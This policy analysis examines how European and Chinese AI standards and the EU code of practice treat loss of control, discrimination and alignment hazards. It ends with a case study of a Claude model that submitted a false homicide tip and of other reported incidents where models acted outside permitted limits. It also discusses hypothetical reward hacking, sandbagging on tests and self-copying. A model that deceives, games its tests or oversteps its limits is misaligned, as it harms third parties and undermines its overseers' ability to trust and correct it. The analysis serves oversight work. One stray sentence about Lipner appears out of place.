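The quality management standard allows a closer comparison, because many of the same people had already written an international one. An interviewee estimated that 80 per cent of JTC 21's experts also sat on SC 42, the international AI committee that produced ISO/IEC 42001. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management in early 2025.

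Large technology companies wanted Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, according to an expert who served on both committees. This would have saved much work for companies that already had a certificate. The European Commission ruled it out because the Act and the international standard define "risk" differently. ISO defines it in relation to an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

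Suppose a recruitment company's software has a 2 per cent chance of causing a discrimination scandal that would cost €1 million, and would otherwise earn an extra €500,000. The expected loss is only €20,000, so a manager considering the company's objectives might accept the risk. Under the Act, the harm is to the rejected applicants, and the company's earnings do not offset it.

The expert who sat on both committees said that nobody challenged ISO's definition in SC 42, and that the first challenge came in JTC 21, where the drafters were writing for a law. The argument delayed work on the standard by more than a year. The members eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keep what fitted and change the rest. Their training had not changed and most still had the same employers, so the mandate best explains why the definition was challenged in one committee and not the other.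 Lipner had similarly written about integrity after he left the Air Force's secrecy research for a commercial computer maker.

#### Two layers

EN 18286 sets requirements for both the organisation and the product. The organisational requirements resemble those in ISO/IEC 42001. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, would have to make someone responsible for compliance, train its staff, keep documents, audit itself and correct its mistakes. The product requirements resemble those in ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. The company would have to write down what the software must do, review its design, test it, control later changes, monitor its performance after sale and report serious incidents. CEN classifies the whole document under management systems, a category that fits the organisational requirements better than the product requirements.

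The law required most of this. Article 17 of the AI Act lists thirteen things a quality management system must include. By a rough count, eight concern the product and its life cycle, including design control, testing, data management and monitoring after sale. The other five concern the organisation, including record-keeping and who is accountable for what. The committee could not have met the request with a standard on the organisation alone.

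The resemblance to medical device rules also predates the committee. Like the AI Act, the EU's 2017 medical device regulation lists thirteen elements of a quality management system. The first element in both laws is a strategy for regulatory compliance, in almost the same words. Officials who had spent years on product safety law had therefore settled much of the form of these requirements before any standards expert saw them. The mandate and the drafters' professions are less separate as explanations than they look, because the people who write a mandate also have professional habits.

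The drafters had more choice over definitions. The October 2025 draft defines quality only as meeting regulatory requirements. Because the drafters also removed the words "degree of", a product either has quality or lacks it, and a system that barely meets the rules has as much quality as one that is far safer. ISO 13485 had already moved in this direction by dropping ISO 9001's emphasis on customer satisfaction. This makes sense in medicine, where a surgeon may be satisfied with an implant that leaks.

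The definition is less suited to a hazard that no regulation names. Suppose the recruitment software writes a summary of each applicant, and its developers reward it whenever a recruiter invites someone from the top of its list. It may learn to exaggerate those applicants' experience. This can happen without an attacker or a broken part, and recruiters may be satisfied with the software for months. EN 18286 would help if the company had already made truthful summaries a requirement, because the company would then have to test the summaries and keep the results. Monitoring after sale might also reveal the problem once there had been enough disappointing interviews. But the draft doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the training rewards exaggeration. The companion standard on risk management would have to do that.

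Commission officials add another pressure by reviewing drafts against a checklist. Under it, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should apply to the product, not to a company's competence or resources. This last rule is an odd fit for a quality management standard, since Article 17 itself requires companies to manage resources. For an alignment hazard, the rule on reproducible tests is probably the greater obstacle.

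### Time, money and secrecy

Taking part takes a lot of time and money. One interviewee from a small company spent 300 hours a year on a single working group, or about a day a week. Those who tried to follow everything had up to eleven hours of meetings a week, and some used two computers to attend two meetings at once. International meetings were often late at night for Europeans because SC 42's secretariat is in the United States.

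Standards bodies don't pay the experts. Large companies treat the work as part of someone's job, while academics have to ask their universities for support or apply for travel grants, which they often don't get. Academics also lose research time and can't list a standard among their publications, because the experts' names don't appear on it. An expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to the documents had taken nine months.

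The EU funds four organisations to represent groups that would otherwise struggle to attend: small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The European Commission's grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation, and must cover their work on standards in every subject. These organisations have had influence. The small business group leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the risk management standard, and CEN-CENELEC quotes ANEC as saying that it pressed for clear requirements and accountability. StandICT.eu, a programme that gives grants to standards experts, lists Christian Grafenauer of Germany as a convenor on its page for EN 18286, which is more than outsiders know about most of the drafters.

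Alignment research is not one of the four funded interests. A researcher who wants to join has to go through a national standards body, which usually charges a fee, though academics and people from small businesses are exempt. The Commission names 5Rights (children's rights), Equinet (equality) and Algorithm Audit (biased algorithms) as examples of other active civil society groups. Their presence helps explain why the committee has argued so much about discrimination.

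Secrecy makes this hard to study. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies and forbid members to reveal who attended meetings. The committee's platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Many working groups now ask members to display their employer, according to Gornet, but a consultant can name the consultancy and leave out the client. Members rejected a proposal to record future meetings.

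Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission thirteen questions and requested a list of the members' names and affiliations. She also doubted the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how, because the Court of Justice had held that the Commission must monitor their work in detail.

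The European Commission replied that it had no record of the affiliations. It accepted a duty to monitor the work and said that five officials from the unit supervising the AI Act followed the committee. But it insisted that the standards bodies decided the technical content. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude every company that provides AI. Those companies supply much of the committee's technical knowledge, but publishing the names of members' employers would not exclude them. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman sent the Commission a further request.

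The two sides also disagree about when the public may see the documents. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that this applies only once it has cited a standard, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On that view, the public has a right to read a standard only when it is too late to add a hazard to it. Outsiders can comment during the public enquiry, but without knowing what the drafters have already discussed and rejected.

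### Alignment researchers on the committee

A few alignment researchers have joined despite these barriers. Koen Holtman, a Dutch computer scientist, had published mathematical designs for AI agents that do not resist being corrected or switched off. Holtman also knew how standards bodies work, having co-written a technical specification for the web in the 1990s. James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management, has worked on JTC 21's risk management standard, which has the most room to address alignment failures.

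Holtman also helped start the AI Standards Lab, a small group that writes material for standards committees to use. In 2024 it published a long catalogue of risk sources and precautions for general-purpose AI. The catalogue covers models that exploit flaws in their instructions or rewards and models that deceive people. The text is in the public domain so that drafters can copy it without a copyright dispute.

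This was a sensible use of a few people's time because it gave them the advantage that Shrishak saw in companies with a ready-made policy. When a researcher who objects that a draft ignores deception also brings a definition, an example and a proposed requirement, the others can vote on the proposal instead of having to work out a solution themselves.

It is still unclear how much the researchers have changed the standards. Experts contribute anonymously and the drafts are confidential, so outsiders can't trace a sentence to Holtman or Gealy. EN 18286, the only finished standard, leaves the details of hazards to other standards. The published version of prEN 18228 will be a better test of the researchers' influence. If it names hazards such as reward hacking that the older ISO/IEC lists left out, that would support the view that new professions add new hazards to the standards. Even then,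 the drafters could have learned about these hazards from the news, because AI companies have reported many such cases since 2025.

### Whether the science is ready

Some of the committee's members doubt that anyone can standardise AI yet. One of Gornet's interviewees contrasted AI with medical devices, where experts have agreed on the state of the art for years. Another pointed out that a standard takes almost three years to write, and wondered whether it would be obsolete on publication. JTC 21 began work before ChatGPT existed, and its first standard for the Act took effect five years later, when companies were already using AI agents.

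A bad requirement can also do harm. If a drafter in 2023 had written a fixed test for deception, developers might have trained their models to pass it, and newer models might have recognised it as a test. Gornet found no standard that set a pass mark for fairness, and thinks setting one would be dangerous because companies would do the minimum needed to reach it.

But the argument that the field is too immature is also convenient for people who would rather not have a requirement. Experts from outside the large companies told Gornet that industry representatives called the field immature whenever someone proposed a metric. The argument may still be right, and an academic interviewee with no product to sell also feared that precise but badly chosen requirements could kill the industry. The committee should therefore ask what exactly is too immature.

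Part of the difficulty is that the Act covers exam marking, border control and medical devices in the same articles. Gornet found much more precise measures in standards for face recognition and other biometric systems, where drafters know what the system does and what counts as a mistake. NIST's tests compare error rates between groups of people, and some of its measures were ahead of the academic literature. The same science can therefore be ready to support standards for one use but not for AI in general, and Gornet recommends writing more standards for particular sectors.

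The drafters could also treat alignment failures as they treated fundamental rights, by telling providers to assess the harm and record what they did about it. Immature science is a good reason not to set a pass mark, but it does less to justify omitting alignment failures altogether.

Such a requirement could even meet the Commission's demand for reproducible tests if it fixed the procedure and not the result. A provider might run an agent 200 times on tasks that look like a test and 200 times on matching tasks that look like ordinary work. Suppose the agent breaks its instructions twice in the first set and fourteen times in the second, which is 1 per cent against 7 per cent. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

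√(0.01 × 0.99 / 200 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 200) = 0.019

or about 2 percentage points. The gap of 6 points is three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The provider would then have to report the gap and say what it had done about it, and another laboratory could repeat the procedure. The weak point is the second set of tasks, because the result means little if the agent can tell that those are a test too.

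## Two documents that name loss of control: the EU code of practice and China's framework

The AI Act deals with general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, separately from high-risk systems. Companies whose models could pose "systemic risk" have to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission appointed independent experts to explain how, instead of waiting for a standards committee. The experts wrote a code of practice in nine months, and it came out on 10 July 2025. Loss of control is one of four risks that every company following the code must assess.

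China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, also warns that AI could escape human control, but it came from a cybersecurity committee. Security specialists usually look for attackers, and most people would expect this warning from AI researchers, so the framework is a good test of how much a drafter's profession matters.

### Nine drafters

*The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes an opening meeting in 2024 with nearly 1,000 attendees. Companies, academics and campaigners could comment on drafts, but the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups wrote them. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the nine leaders of the other three wrote the safety and security chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists its writers on the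 title page, whereas the drafters of European standards are anonymous.

| Drafter | Working group | Field and background when appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald (chair) | Risk assessment | AI for science and medicine, Medical University of Vienna |
| Marta Ziosi | Risk assessment | Standards for advanced AI, Oxford; doctoral work on algorithmic bias |
| Alexander Zacherl | Risk assessment | Systems design; helped build the technical team at Britain's AI Safety Institute |
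| Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Technical mitigation | Machine learning, Université de Montréal |
| Daniel Privitera | Technical mitigation | AI policy; founder of the KIRA Center in Berlin |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Technical mitigation | Doctoral research on AI, Cambridge; co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute |
| Marietje Schaake (chair) | Company governance | Technology policy, Stanford; former Member of the European Parliament |
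| Markus Anderljung | Company governance | AI regulation; former consultant at EY |
| Anka Reuel | Company governance | Doctoral research in computer science, Stanford |

Most of the code's drafters came from AI research or AI policy, and none had made a career in quality management or functional safety. Only some had done technical work on alignment, but several had spent years working on the dangers of advanced AI. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads an international scientific report on AI safety, and Privitera was its lead writer.

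Some people in industry disliked the arrangement. *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that companies providing these models made up only about 4 per cent of participants, and questioned the choice of chairs. The chairs assumed that their chapter would apply to five to fifteen companies.

### What a company has to do

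The EU code of practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, lists four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the results with limits it sets itself, which must be measurable and include at least one beyond what the model can currently do. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it until further precautions make the risk acceptable. The company therefore has much of the freedom that ISO/IEC 42001 allows, but it can't leave loss of control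 off its list of risks.

The drafters also distinguish between what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). A model that could deceive its users might never do so. The list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals, power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for the duties that the law would impose on a person. Reward hacking is the most obvious omission, although a company could treat it as a kind of misalignment.

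The security requirements differ from most others because they treat the model as a possible intruder. The glossary's definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by AI models as well as by disgruntled employees. The same short list of precautions therefore calls for background checks on staff and for sandboxes, or closed computing environments, to stop a model from copying itself out. If a model does copy itself out, the company must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved.

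#### Testing a model that may hold back

Companies must minimise the risk that a model deceives them during tests, for example by deliberately performing badly. They do this partly through elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools and extra training to bring out everything the model can do.

Suppose a company tests a model on 50 tasks that involve hiding actions from a monitor, and sets the limit at half of them. The model completes 18 (36 per cent), so the company would release it. After elicitation, it completes 29 (58 per cent), which is over the limit. Elicitation works better for capabilities than for propensities, however, because researchers can train a model to try its hardest but have no equally reliable way to make it behave as it would when nobody is testing it.

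The chapter partly deals with this by requiring "external validity", which means that test results should be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Companies can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use. Evaluators also need enough time, and the drafters suggest at least 20 working days for most tests.

Regulators see only some of the evidence. For each relevant test, a company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model did. If the model misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs, the chance that five examples include a case is

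1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096

or about one in ten. The office would need 149 examples for a 95 per cent chance. It can ask for more, and the company must also hand over any runs that materially affect its understanding of the risk, but the company is the one that decides which runs those are.

Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. A company can skip this if it looks for qualified evaluators early and finds none, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To show this, it must run capability benchmarks, and the new model can't score higher than the earlier one. The company doesn't have to run an equivalent test of propensities. It only has to be unaware of any difference that would materially increase the risk. An equally capable but more deceptive model could pass if nobody had noticed the deception.

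These weaknesses matter more now that the Commission is investigating real incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, what they changed afterwards, and whether new models are harder to monitor. An open letter summarised in the same newsletter objects that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

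### One idea from alignment research and one from banking

The code's list of dangerous capabilities fairly clearly comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues. The paper proposed testing models for nine abilities (quoted in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025), and eight of them have a close counterpart in the code.

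| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Deception; persuasion and manipulation | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Political strategy | No close counterpart |
| Weapons acquisition | Acquiring or spreading weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising |
| AI development | Automating AI research and development |
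| Situational awareness | Self-reasoning, including knowing when it is under evaluation |
| Self-proliferation | Self-replication and self-improvement |

Two of the nine drafters, Bengio and Anderljung, co-wrote the probable source with Shevlane. This is the best evidence that the drafters' own field shaped the code. But the drafters may also have taken the list from AI companies, because Scholefield and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were already testing for some of these abilities. Either way, the idea began in research on the risks of advanced AI, and the companies could accept it partly because they had already started such testing.

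In *The EU Code of Practice*, a speaker at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, calls the code's lists of capabilities and propensities "pretty state-of-the-art" and the best of their kind.

The chapter's rules on who is responsible for risk have an older source. They divide the work into four roles:

- Ownership: the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
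- Support and monitoring: another executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks how they do it, and can't also be in charge of research or products.
- Assurance: an internal auditor or similar person reports on whether the whole arrangement is adequate.
- Oversight: a committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises everyone else.

The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates these rules to best practice in other safety-critical industries. The rules closely resemble the "three lines of defence" that banks and insurers have used for years. In that scheme, the people who take a risk manage it, a separate risk department checks them, and internal auditors check both. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends the same scheme for AI developers,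 with the research team as the first line.

The drafters didn't need Anderljung, a former EY consultant, to think of the three lines. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, had proposed in 2022 that AI companies use them. The White House accord of September 2026 has similar layers, although company heads and officials drafted it. People from several trades chose the same remedy, so their training can't be the main reason for the choice.

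### Control was already in the law

The drafters' training also doesn't explain why the code covers loss of control. The AI Act had already repeated the Bletchley declaration's phrase about control and "alignment with human intent" in Recital 110, part of the explanatory text before its articles. The recital also names weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Samwald and colleagues cite it as part of the legal basis for identifying risks.

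Lawyers working from this mandate would probably have mentioned control too, but they would have been less likely to add resistance to goal modification or to require precautions against a model that underperforms on purpose. The drafters' expertise is clearest in these details, which turn a vague phrase into something a company can test.

NIST, by contrast, had cut deceptive behaviour from its generative AI profile in July 2024. The European drafters had another year of evidence, but they also adopted a precautionary principle for risks that the data are too poor to assess fully.

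### How discrimination became optional

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), points out that Recital 110 also names harmful bias and discrimination. The drafters therefore had a mandate to address both hazards, but in the end they made only loss of control compulsory.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Treatment of discrimination |
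|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation, loss of human oversight, discrimination | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control | On a list for "potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example that companies must draw on when compiling their own list of risks |

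Critics had complained about the balance from the start. CDT (2024) objected that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over current harm to fundamental rights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, warned that work on poorly understood risks would take resources from risks with better evidence. It also thought small developers would suffer most, because they could not share solutions without a scientific consensus. Many people at Hugging Face are machine-learning specialists, so machine-learning training alone does not lead people to put loss of control first.

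The third draft caused a bigger quarrel. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from children's rights, digital rights and other groups, argued that companies could now choose which harms to investigate, and so could leave out child sexual abuse images, intimate images shared without consent, and discrimination. Groups that worry about these harms may also worry about loss of control. The signatories included Pour Demain and The Future Society, which in November 2026 also called for full enforcement of the rules on loss of control.

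#### What the companies asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl before the final text came out, reports that companies had much better access to the drafters than other participants. The chairs held special workshops for companies that provide AI models. Around 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to insiders, did not receive the minutes. In ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They couldn't unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

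Google and Microsoft used identical wording in confidential papers to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. The third draft made that change. Neither company is reported to have asked the drafters to remove loss of control.

The companies also had a strong bargaining position because the code was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened not to sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. A civil society representative told the investigators that a code without the companies' signatures would be "a joke". At the time, the Commission was promising to reduce burdens on business, and the American government was pressing it to weaken the rules.

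Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and a lobbying paper does not always cause the changes that follow it. The drafters may have reached the same view for legal reasons. But companies clearly influenced other parts of the text. They fought hardest over copyright, and the third draft replaced several firm duties with "reasonable efforts". A non-profit representative said that companies resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation far less.

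#### The chairs' replies

In their published explanation of the third draft, the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The civil society letter quotes this explanation and responds that all but one of these frameworks did little about human rights or child sexual abuse material. This objection is serious because a code that copies the companies' frameworks will have the same gaps.

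The chairs also argued that harm to fundamental rights appears more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model, so the company that builds the product should deal with it. Suppose a recruitment firm uses a general-purpose model that ranks women's applications lower. The firm knows what jobs it is filling and can test the rankings, which supports the chairs' argument. But if the bias comes from the model's training, thousands of other customers inherit it, and some will use the model for purposes that the high-risk rules don't cover. The model's developer is often best placed to correct it for everyone.

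Their legal argument is stronger. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one, so discrimination may not qualify as a systemic risk. Helping someone develop a biological weapon is much more likely to require an advanced model. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes and disputes this reading. The same definition explicitly includes serious effects on fundamental rights, and representatives of the legislators who negotiated the Act told the Commission that they had not meant to narrow it. In December, under the same law, the drafters had made it compulsory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination.

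The final text partly addressed the critics' concerns. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights as one of five broad types, with examples including discrimination, privacy and abusive images. The list of propensities also includes discriminatory bias. But a company can still drop a risk by concluding that it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, as long as the company describes how it identified its risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that the descriptions of the four compulsory risks barely mention fundamental rights, except under harmful manipulation.

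Lobbying and the legal definition are more likely reasons for this omission than the drafters' training or a lack of tests. Ziosi had studied algorithmic bias for a doctorate, and the scientific report led by Bengio describes discrimination and abusive images as established harms. Researchers also have better tests for bias than for loss of control. The drafters' background may still have affected what they were willing to give up under pressure, but nobody outside the negotiations can confirm this.

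#### Control lost without a misaligned model

The drafters' background better explains a less obvious gap. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that the code's definition of loss of control isn't complete enough to guide consistent oversight, and that most existing frameworks concentrate on misaligned models, such as ones that deceive or scheme.

People could also lose control of a well-behaved model. For example, a company might let AI agents change its internal software. If they make 2,000 changes a day and its engineers can review only 200, then after a month the software would depend on tens of thousands of changes that no person has read, and reversing them could break it. Tests for deception would not detect this problem, because each agent followed its instructions and hid nothing.

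A safety engineer trained in Nancy Leveson's methods would probably notice this problem sooner than an alignment researcher. Nearly all the causes in the code's definition of loss of control concern the model's abilities and tendencies. The code does list the level of human oversight as a source of risk, so a careful company could still find the problem.

### A cybersecurity committee in China

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The committee works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content as well as data and network security. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, led the revision with AI institutes, research organisations and companies.

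The first version of China's framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. At the end of a group of ethical risks, the drafters warn that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. These security specialists put discrimination in the same group as loss of control, while the Europeans treated the two very differently.

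Their remedies for loss of control are much less detailed than their description of it. The first version recommends emergency controls for AI in important sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, a precaution familiar to any incident-response team. It has no equivalent of the European requirements on elicitation or on models that underperform in tests. Version 2.0 goes further and makes preventing loss of control one of its governing principles.

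The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which partly explains why a cybersecurity committee took up AI safety. The word appears in the committee's name, where translators write "cybersecurity", and in the framework's title, where the official English version has "safety". Protecting a network from intruders and protecting people from a dangerous machine are both *anquan*, so a committee responsible for one can take up the other without changing its vocabulary, though in English it seems to have moved into another profession's subject.

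A broad word makes it easier to include a hazard but doesn't explain where the idea came from. In February 2024, TC260's security guidance for generative AI had already urged companies to be cautious about systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. China had signed the Bletchley declaration three months earlier. The Chinese committee and the European legislators were therefore both working after their governments had agreed that control was a problem.

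Outside researchers may also have influenced China's framework. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" that AI should not cross. These included copying or improving itself without human approval, and seeking power. The framework, published six months later, includes both self-replication and power-seeking. It also refers to self-awareness, which is less typical of alignment research, where most people care about what a system does and not whether it is conscious. The European drafters wrote more narrowly of "self-reasoning", such as a model's ability to detect that someone is evaluating it. Researchers can at least try to test for that ability. The Chinese framework does not attribute the passage to anyone, so its similarity to the Beijing statement is only suggestive evidence of the scientists' influence.

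The standards that companies have to meet concern other hazards. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025 and sets out how services must label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. A standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November. It is formally voluntary, although companies need to pass a security assessment before offering many such services to the public.

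That standard grew out of the February 2024 guidance, which listed 31 risks in a model's content. They included threats to the political system, nine kinds of discrimination, and violations of privacy and other rights. A company had to test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from its test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. Loss of control was not among the 31 risks, and the guidance mentioned it only as something to watch.

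The framework is evidence against the simple claim that drafters name only the hazards of their own profession, because people from cybersecurity included loss of control, which is outside their usual work. It better fits the pattern in which drafters cover an unfamiliar subject thinly when they have a reason to include it. For the detailed standards, the committee's mandate probably matters more than its members' training, since the Cyberspace Administration mainly controls what people can publish online. Chinese computer scientists working for the same regulator might well have produced the same list of 31.

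### Who would write a formal standard

The European code describes itself as a possible starting point for global standards and asks the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years. It has less legal force than a harmonised standard, which the AI Office (2024) named in its call for participants as the route to a presumption of conformity. The code's opening pages state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

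The Commission does not appear to have requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Its 2023 request and the later replacement concern high-risk systems. If it requests one, the work would have to go to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, because EU law recognises only these three to write harmonised standards. JTC 21 would be the most likely committee, although ETSI has a group that specialises in securing AI.

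The nine people who wrote the code would have no automatic place on either committee. Those who joined would have to persuade standards specialists and national delegations, though they would have a finished text to offer.

Such a request would also test the influence of drafters' training much better than comparing Europe with China. The new committee would work under the same articles of the AI Act and for many of the same companies, but its members would have different professional backgrounds. If they kept the sections on security and company governance but dropped the requirements on propensities and on models that hold back in tests, the members' training would be a more likely explanation than the law.

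## One AI incident examined under each standard

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test. No one had attacked the system and nothing had broken, so the case shows how far each profession's checks extend to an AI system that misbehaves on its own.

### The false tip

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide that had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Claude's claim to have seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description.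 Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Anthropic's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or sending anything "destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions".

The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. No investigator had received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic's own report gives 8 October as the date it told them. The police saw no sign of a break-in but called the delay "unacceptable".

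Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude models running commands on an outside server, reaching data that its owners had restricted or charged for, and getting around limits in a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies, and the company briefed the White House. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It explains most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. This explanation fits the false tip poorly, because no restriction was blocking Claude.

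### Checks before the test

A security assessor would have had the best chance of preventing the tip. NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, has a control on least privilege, which limits access to what a task needs and covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as people. Another control blocks network traffic unless someone has approved it. An assessor applying these would have asked why a model in an automated test could send data to any website it visited. Anthropic could have blocked form submissions or given Claude saved copies of the pages without knowing why a model might pose as a witness.

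Anthropic has since done something similar. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works, and moved some public evaluations offline. But a company testing its own model doesn't have to follow the catalogue.

The incident reflects worse on machine-learning evaluators than on security specialists, because the evaluators ran the tests that caused it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

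Four earlier incidents began with a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. A network engineer could have found this by trying to load an outside page before the test started.

Evaluators had examined Haiku. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* covers its safety as an agent, alignment and reward hacking. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic saying that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the company's test for blackmail and similar behaviour. The false tip doesn't contradict that, since posing as a witness isn't blackmail, but it shows how little a perfect score in one scenario may reveal about behaviour in another.

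A quality auditor working from ISO/IEC 42001 would have checked whether Anthropic had a procedure for such tests and whether staff followed it. The list of forbidden actions might well have satisfied the auditor. Claude arguably broke none of the company's rules, unless a false murder tip counts as "destructive", so the auditor might have had no nonconformity to record. The auditor might not have looked at the test at all, because the scope of a company's certificate can exclude its internal experiments.

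A financial-style auditor does better by first asking whether a rule would prevent the loss if everyone followed it. Anthropic's instructions didn't forbid false statements to strangers. An auditor looking for harmful actions that broke none of the rules might have thought of an online form fairly quickly. But no audit standard required anyone to look, and the White House accord promising outside auditors came two months after the tip.

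No clause of IEC 61508 clearly applies, because a false tip, like blackmail, is mostly outside its definition of harm. A functional-safety engineer's methods would still have helped. Process engineers look for a safe state, which here was an unsent form, and a small conventional program between Claude and the website could have enforced it. An analyst using Nancy Leveson's STPA method would also have gone through Claude's possible commands, including "submit", and asked when each could do harm. Anthropic had listed some kinds of bad behaviour, so any it forgot to list were still possible.

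### Seventy-two days

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police. Incident-reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so a deadline could have shortened only the nine-day delay.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to results such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A tip that no investigator received would probably not qualify, even if Haiku had been a high-risk system.

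ISO/IEC 42001's control on communicating incidents covers only "users of the AI system", which excludes the Philadelphia police because they were not using Claude. NIST's 2023 risk management framework fits better, because one of its outcomes is that organisations tell the relevant people about incidents, "including affected communities". The framework is voluntary and sets no deadline for doing so.

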